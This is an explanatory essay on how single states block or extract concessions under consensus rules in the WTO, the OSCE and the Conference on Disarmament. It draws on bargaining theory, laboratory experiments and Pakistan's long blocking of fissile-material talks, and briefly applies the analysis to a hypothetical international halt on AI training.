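# Hostage-taking and linkage under consensus rules, from arms and trade bodies to an AI halt

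## What does a consensus rule allow a single state to do?

Many international bodies decide by consensus, which means a proposal passes without a vote if no member state present formally objects. Any member, however small, can therefore block a decision that all the others want, or ask for something in return for letting it through. The request may concern the decision itself, such as a change of wording, or another matter entirely. Blocking a decision to get something unrelated is commonly called hostage-taking.

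Much of the experience with such blocking comes from three organisations. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiates arms control treaties among 65 member states, including every state that possesses nuclear weapons (The Express Tribune, 2026). Rule 18 of its rules of procedure requires it to conduct all its work by consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) writes and administers trade rules for 166 members. Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they decide by consensus and almost never use the vote their treaty allows when consensus fails. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) works on military security, conflict and human rights among 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It requires consensus in all four of its decision-making bodies, with a few narrow exceptions.

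### Consensus and unanimity

People often use the two words as if they meant the same thing. They don't, and the WTO's founding treaty contains both rules.

Under footnote 1 to Article IX:1 of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a WTO body has decided by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects to the proposal. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, a note for the South Centre (an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries), identifies three conditions: a meeting takes place, members attend it, and none of them formally objects. The South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) notes that WTO bodies cannot loosen this standard through their own rules of procedure, because those rules rank below the treaty.

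Unanimity is a stricter rule, under which a decision passes only if every state votes for it. Article X:2 of the same treaty comes close to this. An amendment to the article on decision-making, or to a handful of core trade provisions, takes effect only when every member has accepted it by depositing a document. A government can therefore block such an amendment by doing nothing, whereas under Article IX:1 doing nothing lets a decision pass. The Helsinki Commission (2017), a US government body that follows the OSCE, makes the same distinction for the OSCE between tacit agreement and an affirmative vote.

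Under a consensus rule, one state's objection prevents consensus however many states are in favour, as two UN arms negotiations show. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two officials of the UN disarmament office, describes a 2018 conference on small arms at which 98 states voted for the final document and none against. The vote was unanimous, but the states had not adopted the document by consensus in the strict sense, because one of them had objected to adopting it that way and others had then called a vote. At the last negotiating conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, in March 2013, the text had overwhelming support, but Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected. Some delegations argued that such broad support amounted to consensus, but the president of the conference ruled that it did not.

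### Silence, absence and dissociation

Consensus requires only that no state objects, so a state can consent by doing nothing. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (OSCE, 2006), a state that stays away from a meeting has not objected, and the others may go ahead. OSCE states may also decide without meeting if they first agree by consensus to use a silence procedure, in which a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline.

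A state can therefore block a decision only if it is paying attention. In February 2026 the chair of the WTO's negotiations on fisheries subsidies announced that he would recommend sending a draft decision to ministers unless members indicated otherwise by 2 March. He began to reconsider after members reacted. Naidu objects that without a meeting members lose the chance to speak and put their positions on record, and that this may hurt poor countries most, because their small delegations cannot follow several informal processes at once. That seems right as far as it goes, since a veto that must be used by a set date is less useful to a mission of three people than to one of thirty.

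The objection must also be formal. Under the early rules of the Helsinki process, from which the OSCE grew, an objection counted only if the representative submitted it "as constituting an obstacle" to the decision, as quoted in CVCE's *The procedures and mechanisms of the OSCE*. In a meeting, it can be hard to tell a formal objection from a complaint. In December 2025 the chair of the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, invited members to endorse an assessment of preparations for the next conference, and the minutes record that the Council "so agreed". The United States immediately protested that it had agreed to nothing. According to Naidu, the chair did not treat the protest as a formal objection and carried on after replying that members had endorsed only the general focus of the work.

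A state that dislikes parts of a text can join consensus and still put its objections on record. At the UN it can explain its position, and at the OSCE it can enter a formal reservation or an interpretative statement. It can also dissociate itself, letting the text pass but declaring that it does not regard itself as bound by some or all of it. When a UN working group on cybersecurity adopted its final report in July 2025, the United States dissociated itself from four paragraphs because they referred to gender and to the UN's development goals. Russia dissociated itself from a whole UN framework on managing ammunition stocks and later announced that it would not comply with it or submit reports. Ebo and Prizeman worry that the practice encourages states to pick and choose, but they also recognise that it preserves consensus, since a state with a serious complaint need not block the whole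 text.

Dissociation only helps with some decisions, though. It suits a text that asks each state to do something separately, because one state can drop out while the rest carry on. It doesn't work for a budget, an appointment or the end of a common restriction. A body of 57 states, for example, cannot appoint a secretary-general for only 56 of them. A state that dislikes such a decision can put its complaint on record, but the decision will still take effect for every member unless the state blocks it.

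### The default outcome

Under a consensus rule, a single state can block a decision but cannot replace the proposed text with its own. A block leaves every state with the default outcome, which is whatever happens if the body takes no decision. The blocker's power comes from that default, and so does the effect of the block.

Usually the default is that things stay as they are. Consensus "inherently favours the status quo", in the words of *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). If WTO members cannot agree on new trade rules, the old ones continue to apply. If the Conference on Disarmament cannot agree on a mandate, negotiations do not start. A state that is content with the existing position loses nothing by waiting, while the states that want change bear the whole cost of delay. (How much a blocker can charge for that is a question for bargaining theory.)

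The outcome when a state blocks a decision can be uncomfortable, and it need not resemble the status quo. The Helsinki Commission's *The Consensus Rule* (2020) lists appointments, budgets and new commitments among the decisions that one OSCE state can block. Blocking a new commitment leaves the organisation as it was, but if an appointment is about to expire, blocking its renewal leaves the office empty.

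A state can also block talks before there is anything to adopt, so one that fears the result of a negotiation can keep it from starting. A WTO body must approve its agenda by consensus, and Van den Bossche reports that members have occasionally refused, so the meeting did not take place. The Conference on Disarmament must agree on a programme of work before it can negotiate. In the decision on its work for 2022, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" over the start of negotiations.

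Drafters can write a consensus rule so that a proposal passes by default unless states agree to reject it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (*Section 4. The Authority*) set up a body to control mining on the deep seabed. Under the Convention's original wording, if an expert commission recommended a mining plan, the body's 36-member Council could stop it only by a consensus to disapprove, not counting the states that had applied for or sponsored the plan. A single objection could delay the plan by sending it to conciliation but could not block it, and the plan would go ahead if even one of the remaining states supported it.

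Anyone who drafted an AI halt would face the same choice. Such a halt would be an international agreement to stop training AI models above a set level until a decision ends it. None is in force, so any account of how one might end is an inference from existing bodies and published drafts. A halt without an end date needs a rule for who decides to end it and how many of them must agree. If that decision required consensus, the halt would continue by default, and any one party could keep the restriction on all the others by objecting. If the halt had a fixed end date and renewal required consensus, any one party could end it by blocking renewal.

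### Objection, linkage and hostage-taking

Under a consensus rule, a state can normally block a decision without giving reasons. Van den Bossche explains that WTO members were expected to block only when a vital national interest was at stake, as under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO. The text of Article IX:1 does not require this. When a group of members proposed in 2024 that all should commit to "responsible" consensus, African, Caribbean and Pacific states replied that the treaty contains no such qualifier and that they would not accept one.

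The Law of the Sea Convention sets an unusual procedure for the few matters that the seabed Council must decide by consensus. The Council's president has 14 days to find out whether anyone would formally object to a proposal. If so, the president has three days to convene a conciliation committee of at most nine Council members, which has another 14 days to find a text that everyone can accept. If the committee fails, the objecting state can still block the proposal, but the committee must report the grounds for the opposition.

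Elsewhere an observer has to infer states' reasons from their actions, and it matters a great deal which of three things is happening.

A state may object to a decision on its merits, because it prefers the default and not because it wants a concession on another subject. Russia broke consensus on the last day of the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty over the draft's language on Ukraine. Even if the objection was a bad one, it concerned the text under discussion, and the consensus rule exists to protect objections of this kind.

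A state may also make its consent on one matter depend on the result of another. This is called linkage, and much of it is ordinary negotiation. Members of the Conference on Disarmament want talks on different subjects, such as a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, a convention to abolish nuclear weapons, and binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. A member might accept talks on fissile material only if the programme of work also includes talks on those promises. Both items are then openly in one package, so the other members can weigh one against the other.

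Hostage-taking is a narrower practice, in which a state that could accept a decision on its merits blocks it to obtain something else. For example, a government might have no objection to an organisation's budget but refuse to let it pass until a neighbour drops an unrelated lawsuit. It blocks the budget only because the other members need it that week.

A reader can sort most cases by asking whether the state would accept the decision if the other matter were settled, and whether that matter is relevant to the decision.

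| Kind of block | Would it accept the decision if the other matter were settled? | Does the other matter bear on the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Objection on the merits | No | Does not arise |
| Open linkage | Yes | Yes |
| Hostage-taking | Yes | No |

When states have agreed in advance to settle several matters together, each matter counts as bearing on the others, even if the subjects are far apart, because the states have made the exchange part of the deal. The test identifies a demand that the blocking state has attached on its own to a decision the others thought was separate.

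The test is hard to apply because a hostage-taker has every reason to present its demand as a matter of principle, and because motives can be mixed. In 2024, India refused to let 126 WTO members add an investment agreement to the organisation's rulebook. Those members were frustrated that the block rested on what Van den Bossche calls "unrelated" grievances (the quotation marks are his). India wanted older negotiations settled first, which looks like linkage or even hostage-taking. But it also rejected on principle any WTO negotiation that the whole membership had not approved, which is an objection to the agreement itself.

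The state that speaks up is not always the only one that objects. Ebo and Prizeman note that others who share its view can "hide behind" it and let it take the blame. Settling with the visible blocker may then not end the deadlock, because another state that objects has to come forward. A delegation's statements in the meeting are therefore weak evidence of why it objects. Better evidence is whether it proposed changes to the text, whether it had accepted similar decisions before, and above all whether it dropped its objection once the other matter was settled, with the decision itself unchanged.

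## When does blocking pay, and how much can a blocker extract?

A member gains by blocking when the others want a decision more than it does and cannot have one without its consent. How much it can extract depends on what each side would have without a decision and how long each can wait.

### The price of one consent

Suppose a decision would be worth B = 90 to the other members combined and b = 2 to a state that is blocking it. If the body decides nothing, neither side gains or loses. The decision would create 92 in all, and the two sides have to agree on how to divide it.

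Suppose too that the talks come down to one final offer and a coin toss decides which side makes it. If the blocker makes the offer, it can ask for 90, because the others end up with nothing whether they accept or refuse. If the others make it, they can ask for the blocker's 2 for the same reason. The average payment to the blocker is therefore (90 − 2)/2, or 44, which leaves each side with 46. In general the payment is (B − b)/2, and that is all "equal bargaining power" means here.

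Nearly all of the 44 comes from B. A blocker that gained nothing from the decision would get 45, only one more. If the decision were worth 10 to the others instead of 90, the 44 would fall to 4. A state looking for leverage therefore does best to block a decision the others badly need, such as a budget, and its own interest in the subject hardly matters.

Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, prove a more general version. In their model, a randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a sum, and everyone votes. If the proposal fails, the talks either continue or break down for good. If they break down, each player receives a fixed "disagreement value". When every player must agree, each can expect to receive its disagreement value plus an equal share of whatever the agreement adds. The likelihood of breakdown does not change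 this. The model assumes unanimity, but its logic carries over to consensus.

A disagreement value is what the default outcome is worth to a state, so changing the default changes how much a blocker can extract. If failure would leave the others 30 worse off, perhaps because an important office would fall vacant, the amount rises from 44 to 59. If failure would also leave the blocker 30 worse off, the amount returns to 44, because only the difference between the two sides' disagreement values matters. Starting again from 44, a blocker that values the default at 20 can expect 54.

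Patience has a similar effect. Suppose the talks never break down, but each failed round shrinks what a deal is worth, and a coin toss picks the proposer each time. A side's expected share is then proportional to the rate at which delay costs its opponent. If the others lose 3% a round and the blocker loses 1%, the blocker takes three quarters of the 92, which is 69, and the payment is 67. With the rates reversed, it is 21. (In an AI halt, a state behind the leaders might be the patient one.)

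A second blocker reduces the payment each blocker receives but raises the total the others pay. If another state also gains 2 and also blocks, three parties share 94, and each blocker's payment falls to (B − b)/3, or about 29. The others then pay nearly 59 in all. With ten such blockers, each is paid 8 and the others pay 80. Creditors who refuse to join a debt settlement create the same problem.

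| Situation | Payment to each blocker | What the others keep |
|---|---|---|
| One blocker | 44 | 46 |
| One blocker, and failure costs the others 30 | 59 | 31 |
| One blocker, and delay costs the others three times as much | 67 | 23 |
| Two blockers | 29.3 | 31.3 |
| Ten blockers | 8 | 10 |
| A majority can decide without the blocker | 0 | 90 |

A lone blocker gets 44 only because these figures assume that the others bargain as a single party and make no threats of their own. If all 57 members of a body the size of the OSCE bargained separately and equally hard over the same 92, each could expect about 1.6. The state that stood to gain 2 from the decision would then do slightly worse than if nobody had bargained.

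If a majority can take the decision without the blocker, the others have no reason to pay for its consent. They might still pay to avoid calling a vote, up to 10 if that is the value they put on the lost time and bad feeling. Miller and colleagues show that a change of rule can reverse a state's position. In one example, three players divide a sum of 1, and if talks break down, one gets a half and the other two get nothing. When all three must agree, the player with the half to fall back on can expect two thirds. Under majority rule it can expect a quarter, which is less than either of the others can expect and less than it would get if talks broke down. It needs a larger share than they do to vote yes, so the others leave it out.

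### How many states could block

The more states hold a veto, the more likely it is that at least one will use it. If each of n states independently has a 2% chance of blocking, the chance that none blocks is 0.98 to the power n.

| Members | Body of that size | Chance that nobody blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | UN Security Council | 74% |
| 57 | OSCE | 32% |
| 65 | Conference on Disarmament | 27% |
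| 166 | WTO | 3.5% |

Only five members of the Security Council hold a veto. If each independently had a 2% chance of blocking a decision, the decision would have a 90% chance of passing. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate, and the results are very sensitive to it. If each state blocked only one decision in a thousand, a body of 166 would pass 85% of its decisions.

The assumption that states act independently leaves out at least as much. States often act in blocs. If the 166 members of the WTO behaved like 20 blocs, each blocking 2% of the time, the chance of a decision would be 67%, rather than the 3.5% expected if each member acted independently. Some states also stay silent when another state objects for them, so the visible objections understate the number of unwilling states.

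States also differ in how often they block. If one state in a body of 50 always objects and the other 49 never do, the average rate is still 2%, but nothing ever passes. Reintroducing a proposal a year later doesn't help, because the same state will object again. Finally, a state decides whether to block partly based on what it could get, so blocking becomes more likely as the potential gain rises. The calculation is useful as a general warning about large bodies, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular one will do.

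### Payment in other subjects

States usually win each other's consent by offering concessions on other subjects rather than cash. This linkage can make everyone better off or only move gains to the blocker, and outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened.

Two states are considering two proposals. A tariff cut would leave the first state 10 better off and the second 4 worse off. A fishing agreement would leave the first 3 worse off and the second 8 better off. Under a consensus rule, neither proposal passes alone, because the state it hurts will object. If the two are linked, both states agree, because the package leaves the first 7 better off and the second 4 better off.

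The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett developed this argument from the theory of exchange in a 1979 article in *International Organization*. Their argument was unusual at the time, when most of the well-publicised linkages they knew of seemed to be attempts by states to extend bargaining or veto power from one subject to others. The Nixon administration, for instance, had tied Japan's limits on textile exports to the return of Okinawa.

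In the worked example, the decision is worth 90 to the other states and 2 to the blocker, so it needs no link for every state to gain. If the blocker demands a concession that takes 44 from the others and is worth 44 to it, the total stays at 92 and only the distribution changes. But concessions seldom transfer value one for one. If the concession is worth only 20 to the blocker, the link reduces the total by 24, to 68. If the blocker demands a concession that would take 95 from the others, they will refuse, and every state will lose what it would have gained from the decision.

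Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, says that adding an issue to a negotiation can let one side gain by using power, create joint gains, or shrink or destroy the range of terms that both sides would accept. He also warns that complexity and the cost of negotiating may change these results. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, read Tollison and Willett as making the same point about costs. Finding the experts, working out what each side would accept and holding the package together can use up a joint gain of 11.

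A useful test is what the members would have adopted without the link. If neither proposal would have passed alone, the link is probably doing some good. If one would have passed anyway, the state that makes it conditional on the other is using it as leverage. The concession may still benefit the blocker more than it harms the others, but then the states could have traded it separately and given up less in exchange.

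In *Why Collaborate?*, published in *World Politics* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas argued that governments redefine issues, and link them, as their knowledge and objectives change. A link that looks arbitrary to one generation of diplomats may seem obvious to the next. This complicates any rule against "unrelated" demands, because a blocking state can always claim to have seen a connection that the others missed.

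An organisation can also make linkage more believable. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, analysed American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Both were more likely to open their farm markets when an institution tied agriculture to industrial goods in one negotiation. Because the link was formal, they believed they could not get the industrial part of the deal without the agricultural part. The link also changed which groups lobbied at home. Her evidence comes from packages that states had agreed to negotiate together, so it is a much weaker guide to demands that one state attaches to a decision at the last minute, without an institution to back the link.

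### What it costs to require everyone's agreement

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered why anyone would choose a rule that gives each member a veto when a single blocker can extract so much. Miller and Vanberg summarise their argument and test part of it in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013).

Buchanan and Tullock imagine a self-interested person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future decisions they will be on. That person weighs two kinds of cost. "External costs" are the harm that other people's decisions may do them. These fall as the required majority grows and vanish under unanimity, because any member can block a decision. "Decision costs" are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. These rise with the required majority and are highest under unanimity, where each member can hold out for a larger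 share. A sensible person may well accept some risk of losing a vote to get decisions made. The best rule can differ by type of decision, and the case for a veto is stronger where a decision could seriously harm a member.

Guttman objected that unanimity would stop projects that greatly benefit most people but slightly harm a few. Miller and Vanberg reply that if a project is worth that much, the winners can compensate the losers and still gain. They are right in principle, but compensation brings back the hold-up problem, because losers have every reason to exaggerate their losses and people who lose nothing have a reason to pose as losers.

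People with a veto might bargain harder, or they might bargain more softly because they don't want to be the one who sinks a deal. Miller and Vanberg tested this by putting 48 Oxford students into groups of three and asking each group to divide £20. Every failed round cut the sum by 10%. Half of the decisions needed two votes and half needed all three. The students played 15 times, with new partners each time.

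Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. The difference is only just significant at the 5% level, and the researchers admit their test may overstate significance. Part of the gap is arithmetic, since three people are less likely to agree than two. But individual students were also more likely to reject offers of around 30% of the money, which is about the level a player should accept in theory. They rejected these offers 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. The rule made no difference for better offers.

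The students had reason to be careful about saying no under majority rule, because in the last ten games more than three quarters of proposals gave one player nothing. Under unanimity almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%, so a student who said no could expect another decent offer. In the few cases that the researchers could follow, students had turned down 28% on average and were then offered 32%. If the second figure is a share of the reduced sum, they gained an average of 16 pence each (£5.76 instead of £5.60), while the group lost £2.

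*The Calculus of Consent* also conjectures that decision costs grow with the size of the group, and grow faster under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, confirmed only the first part. Proposals failed more often in larger groups, and more often under unanimity, but the effect of unanimity was no stronger in the larger groups. This is somewhat encouraging for large organisations, though laboratory groups are far smaller than the WTO.

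### Players who do not mind failure

States differ in how much they would mind failure. Miller and colleagues studied such differences in a second experiment, in which 240 students in Bilbao divided 100 tokens in groups of three. After each failed proposal, there was a one-in-three chance that the game would end and each player would get a fixed number of tokens. In one version, everyone would get 20, and 77% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule, compared with 46% under unanimity. In the other two versions, one player had much less to fear from failure than the others.

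| Tokens if talks fail | Rule | Proposals passed in first round | Average tokens received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 40 | Majority | 78% | 32.5, 32.4, 30.4 |
| 0, 20, 40 | Unanimity | 30% | 12.5, 27.0, 44.2 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Majority | 79% | 33.1, 33.1, 28.5 |
| 0, 0, 60 | Unanimity | 38% | 12.3, 12.3, 58.7 |

The comfortable player did far better when everyone had to agree, as the model predicts. But each group lost 11 or 12 more tokens under unanimity than under majority rule, because talks more often broke down before the group reached agreement.

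On closer inspection, the payoffs fit the bargaining formula less well. The formula predicts that each player will get about 13 tokens more than if negotiations had failed. In the most unequal version, the two weak players came close to that gain, but the comfortable player averaged 58.7 tokens, slightly less than the 60 it would have had if every negotiation had failed. The other players offered it 51 tokens on average, and it often refused, so its veto protected what it already had but didn't win it anything more.

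The weak players did not gain by refusing either. A player who alone rejected a proposal lost a little on average if failure was worth 20 tokens to them, and a lot if failure was worth nothing. So the students with the least to fall back on sometimes blocked deals they should have taken. Miller and colleagues suggest that people make more mistakes when each mistake loses them less. Under unanimity, three players have to share the gain, so each has less to lose from turning down a fair offer.

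An experiment reviewed by Miller and Vanberg is closer to the Security Council. Kagel and colleagues (2010) gave a veto to only one of three players. That player took a larger share than the others, whether or not it made the proposal, and having a veto player in the group delayed agreement.

Delay can sometimes benefit the group, however. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* cites a result by Eraslan and Merlo (2002) that if the sum to be divided may grow, a majority may settle too early, when the group as a whole would do better to wait. An objector who holds up a bad text could be helping everyone, but a failed first-round proposal looks the same in the data whether the delay helped or hurt.

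### From students to states

Experiments in which students divide money can show that the decision rule itself changes behaviour. The groups faced the same sums and costs of delay, and differed only in the number of votes they needed. Comparing real organisations cannot isolate the rule's effect, because the WTO and a national parliament, for example, differ in many other ways.

The experiments cannot show how often states will block or what they will gain by it. Miller and Vanberg concede that their setting was highly structured, and their students could bargain only by making proposals and voting. Letting players talk does not seem to remove the problem. In the experiment in *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, players could talk before a proposal, at the risk of ending the game, and they talked for longer under unanimity. But diplomats also consult their capitals, redraft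 texts and meet the same colleagues for years.

Real consensus bodies differ from the laboratory in two ways, with opposite effects. The students had to vote yes, whereas a state can let a consensus decision through by keeping quiet, which should make agreement easier. But the students knew exactly what failure was worth to each player, while governments have to guess, so a state that would do badly under the default can act as if it would do well. Miller and colleagues expect that when these values are private, players will act tough to suggest that failure would not hurt them, but only when everyone's consent is required. In the worked example, a blocker that valued the default at 0 but convinced the others that it valued it at 20 would extract 54 instead of 44.

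### Why the others might believe a threat

A hostage-taker could, by definition, accept the decision it is blocking. If the others refuse to make concessions until the last moment, it has to choose between a gain of 2 from accepting and nothing from blocking, so it ought to give in. The others will therefore make concessions only if they believe it would block the decision anyway.

A blocker's own losses affect whether others believe its threat. A government that would give up only 2 might block a decision out of irritation, but one that stood to gain 40 would find it hard to persuade anyone that it would let the decision fail.

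A state may also accept a loss now to protect its reputation. Giving up 2 today is worthwhile if it creates even a one-in-20 chance that the others will later pay 44 for its consent. The others can reason in the same way. If they refuse to pay, they lose the 46 they would have kept, but they come out ahead if refusing deters two later demands of 44. States negotiating in Geneva and Vienna face these calculations all the time, but the students in Oxford did not, because they changed partners after every game.

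Domestic politics can make a government's threat to block credible. Suppose a minister has publicly promised not to consent without a concession, and breaking the promise would bring the government a loss equivalent to 5. Consenting for nothing would now leave it 3 worse off, so it would prefer to block. The promise is also dangerous, because if the other states have made a similar promise not to offer concessions, the decision fails even though every state wanted it. Domestic pressure can also work against a blocker. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, an earlier version of her work on farm trade, argues that broader stakes mobilise lobbies that favour liberalisation. Firms that would lose if the talks collapsed have a reason to complain to their own government.

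The threat of retaliation outside the negotiations makes blocking less attractive. If the others could credibly threaten to make the blocker 20 worse off should the decision fail, the price in the example would drop from 44 to 34. But sanctions and trade restrictions also hurt those who impose them. If carrying out the threat would make the others 20 worse off as well, the price would return to 44, because the two losses cancel out. Retaliation therefore works best against a state that needs the others more than they need it, and a large economy or a military power can block with much less to fear.

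## Why has the Conference on Disarmament been deadlocked since 1996?

The Conference on Disarmament last finished negotiating a treaty in 1996, when it drafted a ban on nuclear test explosions. India blocked the text, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. Since then, several states have held up the Conference's work in turn, for different reasons. Most of the dispute has concerned a proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons.

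### A fresh start every January

The Conference requires consensus on procedure as well as substance. Before talks can begin, the 65 members must agree on an agenda for the year, a programme of work, a chair for each working group and a timetable. They also need consensus to let other states observe. According to its annual report, the Conference received 32 such requests for the 2025 session and granted 16 (Conference on Disarmament, 2025).

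These agreements don't last. When the Conference on Disarmament set up discussion groups in 2022, its decision applied to that session only. The 2024 decision allowed the groups to resume in 2025 only if the members agreed again. Reaching agreement took most of the 2024 session, which opened on 22 January. The members settled the programme on 13 June, and the groups then met on five days.

States that want talks have to win every member's consent each year, and a single opponent can block them by repeating last year's objection. The objector doesn't have to propose a text of its own or persuade anyone, and the Conference takes no vote that would show how few states agree with it.

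*The Conference on Disarmament in 2009* (Acheson, 2009) reports that Chile's deputy foreign minister complained that year about states using the veto to block the start of disarmament negotiations. He accepted that they might need a veto in the final stage, but thought blocking the start was quite different. This is a good distinction, but the Conference's rules don't treat the two stages differently.

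### Space, then verification

In 1995 the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, got every member to agree on terms for negotiating a fissile material cut-off treaty. The members disagreed about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks or only future production, and the Shannon mandate left them free to argue about that once the talks began.

From the late 1990s China, with Russia's support, openly made talks on fissile material conditional on parallel talks on weapons in outer space, which the United States refused. Space was already on the Conference's agenda, and the two subjects were arguably related, since a government worried about American missile defences might want more warheads and therefore more fissile material.

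In November 2025, Russia was still calling for the Conference to begin negotiating a binding agreement on space immediately. It did so in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record.

The United States added another obstacle in 2004, when the Bush administration began to argue that a cut-off treaty could not be verified. Several other members wanted to return to the Shannon mandate, which called for a verifiable treaty. The Obama administration reversed the American position in 2009, and within months the Conference adopted its first programme of work since 1998.

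### The programme of May 2009

The members adopted that programme, document CD/1864, on 29 May 2009. It provided for four working groups on what members call the core issues. One group would negotiate a cut-off treaty on the basis of the Shannon mandate. The other three would only hold discussions, on nuclear disarmament, weapons in space, and assurances that nobody would use nuclear weapons against states without them.

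The groups still needed chairs and a timetable, which also required consensus. Pakistan argued in June that no chair should come from a permanent member of the Security Council, a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or a state in a military alliance or under nuclear protection. The Conference's presidents (six states share the job each year) included this restriction in their first proposals.

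China then objected that the drafts did not specify how long the chairs would serve. Both China and Pakistan wanted the arrangements to apply to 2009 alone, and a new draft in August limited them to that year. Pakistan next asked for a promise of equal time for all four core issues. On 27 August the presidents offered a reference to "undiminished security for all" but not the promise of equal time. Pakistan refused. On 31 August the Conference moved on to writing its annual report, and the programme lapsed when the session ended.

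Pakistan got several of the changes it asked for but moved no closer to consenting, which suggests that chairs and timetables were not its main concern. Its ambassador, Zamir Akram, more or less confirmed this in February 2010. According to UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility*, he said Pakistan had let the programme through because a change of leadership in "one of the major powers" had raised hopes of restraint in nuclear deals with India. By June 2009 those hopes had gone, though the programme had not changed since May.

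The others then had to begin again in January 2010, and Akram briefly held up even the agenda. Auner recounts in *Pakistan Raises New Issues at Stalled CD* that Akram suggested adding missiles and regional conventional arms control to it.

### Pakistan's reasons, and its price

Pakistan says that India has larger stocks of fissile material, and that a ban on future production alone would make the gap permanent. It also says that the gap is widening because of a 2008 decision by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of more than 40 countries that sets guidelines for nuclear exports. The group normally expects a buyer to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection, but it waived this requirement for India, which keeps some of its facilities closed to inspectors. India can now run power stations on imported uranium and save more of its own for weapons. Akram added that India might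 also secretly divert some of the imported material.

He also objected that the treaty would burden Pakistan alone. *Enhancing collective security through action*, which Fihn and Acheson wrote for a disarmament group, summarises his argument that the treaty would not burden nuclear powers that had already declared a halt to production, that Israel had a special status, and that India had its waiver. They agreed that the waiver had damaged efforts against proliferation, but did not accept it as a reason for another year without talks.

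Other states replied that Pakistan could raise these concerns in the negotiations. Germany's ambassador said the four-power talks on Berlin would have achieved nothing if the parties had insisted on resolving every objection first. The Conference's secretary-general could not see how a mere programme of work would harm anyone's security. These arguments are strong, because Pakistan would have kept its veto throughout the negotiations and could have blocked the finished treaty.

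But a veto is harder to use at the end of negotiations, because blocking a treaty that 64 other states are ready to adopt attracts far more pressure than blocking a timetable. The test-ban treaty had also shown that supporters could take a finished text elsewhere. Akram called the offer an invitation to go down a blind alley in total darkness.

Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again* describes how Pakistan blocked a proposed programme in March 2012, even though the programme would only have explored elements of negotiating a treaty. Akram said he could not accept negotiations that did not clearly include the reduction of existing stocks. He had also said that a waiver like India's might address Pakistan's concern. The Conference could not grant one, because that decision belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which also works by consensus.

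| What Pakistan asked for | Response | Bearing on the cut-off talks |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs from neutral states | In the presidents' first proposals | Slight |
| Arrangements for 2009 only | In the August draft | The talks would need fresh consent in 2010 |
| Equal time for four core issues | Left out of the last 2009 draft | The treaty would lose its priority |
| Reduction of existing stocks | Other states offered to discuss it during the talks | It would change what the treaty does |
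| A waiver like India's | No waiver followed | It would ease the imbalance with India from outside the treaty |

Pakistan's demand that the treaty cover existing stocks is an objection on the merits. Pakistan thinks a treaty limited to future production would leave it less secure, and it would think so even if nobody could offer it anything in exchange. Its demand for a waiver is linkage, because the waiver would leave the proposed treaty unchanged and give Pakistan something in return for accepting it. This is linkage of the open kind, though, since the waiver bears directly on how much weapons material each country can produce.

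If a waiver alone would have been enough for Pakistan, its demand about stocks was more an opening position than a principle. This was never tested, because nobody offered Pakistan the waiver. In Zughni's report, Akram says only that it "might" help, and when Pakistan explained its position to the First Committee in 2025, it based its case on stocks and did not mention a waiver. On balance, this looks more like a real objection than hostage-taking, although Pakistan at one point signalled that it might give way in exchange for a waiver.

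The deadlock has lasted so long partly because Pakistan can keep producing fissile material as long as the talks don't start. It has no reason to settle early, and any offer would have to be worth more to it than the freedom to keep producing.

### Is Pakistan alone?

Akram told the Conference in 2010 that many delegations regarded Pakistan's position as legitimate, though he was ready to stand in "splendid isolation" if necessary. If he was right about those delegations, satisfying Pakistan might not end the deadlock.

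The events of 2009 are the best evidence that states hide behind one another's objections. While the Bush administration opposed a verifiable treaty, other opponents could keep quiet. When the United States changed its position, Pakistan and China soon raised difficulties of their own. Acheson concludes that the reversal exposed opponents who had been hidden by earlier US opposition, and suspects there may be more. China's questions about the chairs' terms could have been sincere, but they helped delay a treaty that many expected to constrain its weapons programme.

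American diplomats in Geneva had the same suspicion. Dawn's *Prospects for Launching FMCT Negotiations at the 2010 Conference on Disarmament* (2010) gives extracts from a leaked cable in which they described Pakistan as the sole obstacle but said China's "go slow" approach had given Pakistan cover. They also noticed a small but growing number of members who were reluctant to challenge Pakistan. The cable is useful because its writers did not expect Pakistan or China to read it, but it is one side's account, by officials who were asking Washington for help with a stalled American project.

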